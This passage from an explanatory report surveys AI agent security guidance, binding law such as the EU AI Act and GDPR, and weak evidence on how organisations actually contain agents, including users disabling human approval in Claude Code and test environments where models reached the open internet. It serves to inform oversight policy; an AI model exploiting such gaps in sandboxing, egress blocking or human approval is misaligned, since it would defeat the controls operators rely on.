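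Other work is also at an early stage. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks and countermeasures that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. It will give security teams a useful common vocabulary, but it won't set a minimum level of protection. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. Executive Gov reports that NIST's wider initiative on agent standards has three priorities: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity.

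The European standards body ETSI has published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, which the Five Eyes agencies list as further reading. These requirements cover AI in general rather than browsing agents specifically.

Private organisations have moved faster. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence Release New AI Security Companion Guides* (2026) announced guides that extend the organisation's widely used security controls to language models, agents and the connections between agents and other services. Two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, helped write them. Their experience probably made the guides more practical, but buyers have reason to check whether a recommendation requires the kind of product these companies sell.

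The Five Eyes agencies describe the relevant standards as immature. Until the standards improve, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to favour reversible actions.

### What is binding now

None of the guidance in the table is legally binding on private companies. Johnson describes even the October practices, which followed break-ins at real companies, as voluntary. US federal agencies, however, have to apply the controls in SP 800-53 to their own information systems.

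General laws still apply to agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk, whether an employee or an agent handles the data. It doesn't mention allowlists or sandboxes. A company whose agent leaked customer records would have to show that its protection had been adequate, and a regulator could use published guidance to judge whether it was.

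The EU's AI Act is more specific, but much of it applies to the developers of models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The Act also requires systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring, to have logging, human oversight and a way to interrupt them. These requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so operators of such systems need to check which date applies to them. An agent that compares printer prices would not count as high-risk.

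In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell expects the demands on companies to grow, citing US government procurement requirements, the AI Act and China's new policy on agents. It advises organisations to document how they have reduced the risks. This is useful advice even for a company with no specific legal duty, because an operator that can't show which sites an agent could reach will struggle to defend its choices after an incident.

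Contracts can make voluntary practices mandatory sooner than legislation does. A customer could require its suppliers to follow the Five Eyes guidance, or a developer could give access to a powerful model only to those who follow rules like the ones Anthropic wrote for evaluators. Anthropic is preparing similar practices for partners that use Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

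### What organisations actually do

Evidence about actual practice is much weaker than evidence about recommendations. The AI Agent Index, an academic project, records what developers disclose about their agents. Its 2025 edition covered 30 agents, and for most of them the researchers found no published results of internal safety tests. This is good evidence of poor disclosure, but a developer may test its agent or run it in a sandbox without disclosing it. The index also describes products, so it can't show how customers configure them.

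Surveys of organisations often measure adoption instead of security. Help Net Security cites a 2025 survey by NASCIO, the association of chief information officers of US states and territories. Of the 51 officers surveyed, 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. The sample covers nearly all of the 56 states and inhabited territories, counting the District of Columbia, so chance explains little of the rise.

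The chief information officers surveyed may not know about every tool that employees use, and the question covered generative AI, which includes chatbots that can't take actions. The 82% figure therefore shows that governments need rules for AI, but it doesn't show how many governments use agents or restrict what those agents can reach.

Surveys by companies that sell agent security products need more caution. Such a company benefits if readers believe most organisations are unprepared, and it may recruit respondents from its own customers or mailing lists. Readers should at least look for the number of respondents, how the company found them and the exact wording of the questions.

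Usage data from developers are more direct because they record what people did instead of what they remember or want to admit. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, for example, show that human approval was a standard product feature but that many users had weakened it or switched it off. These figures come from programmers using one product and may not hold for office workers.

Developers' own practice is also uneven. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that included blocking all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Few companies could do as much, so smaller ones will probably depend heavily on the default settings of the products they buy.

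Anthropic acknowledges that in this effort it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where its models reached the real internet. If asked in a June survey whether it blocked outgoing traffic by default, the company could truthfully have answered yes for its clusters, even though a partner's test environment was open to the internet. Surveys would be more informative if organisations also reported what share of their agents the control covers and when it was last tested.
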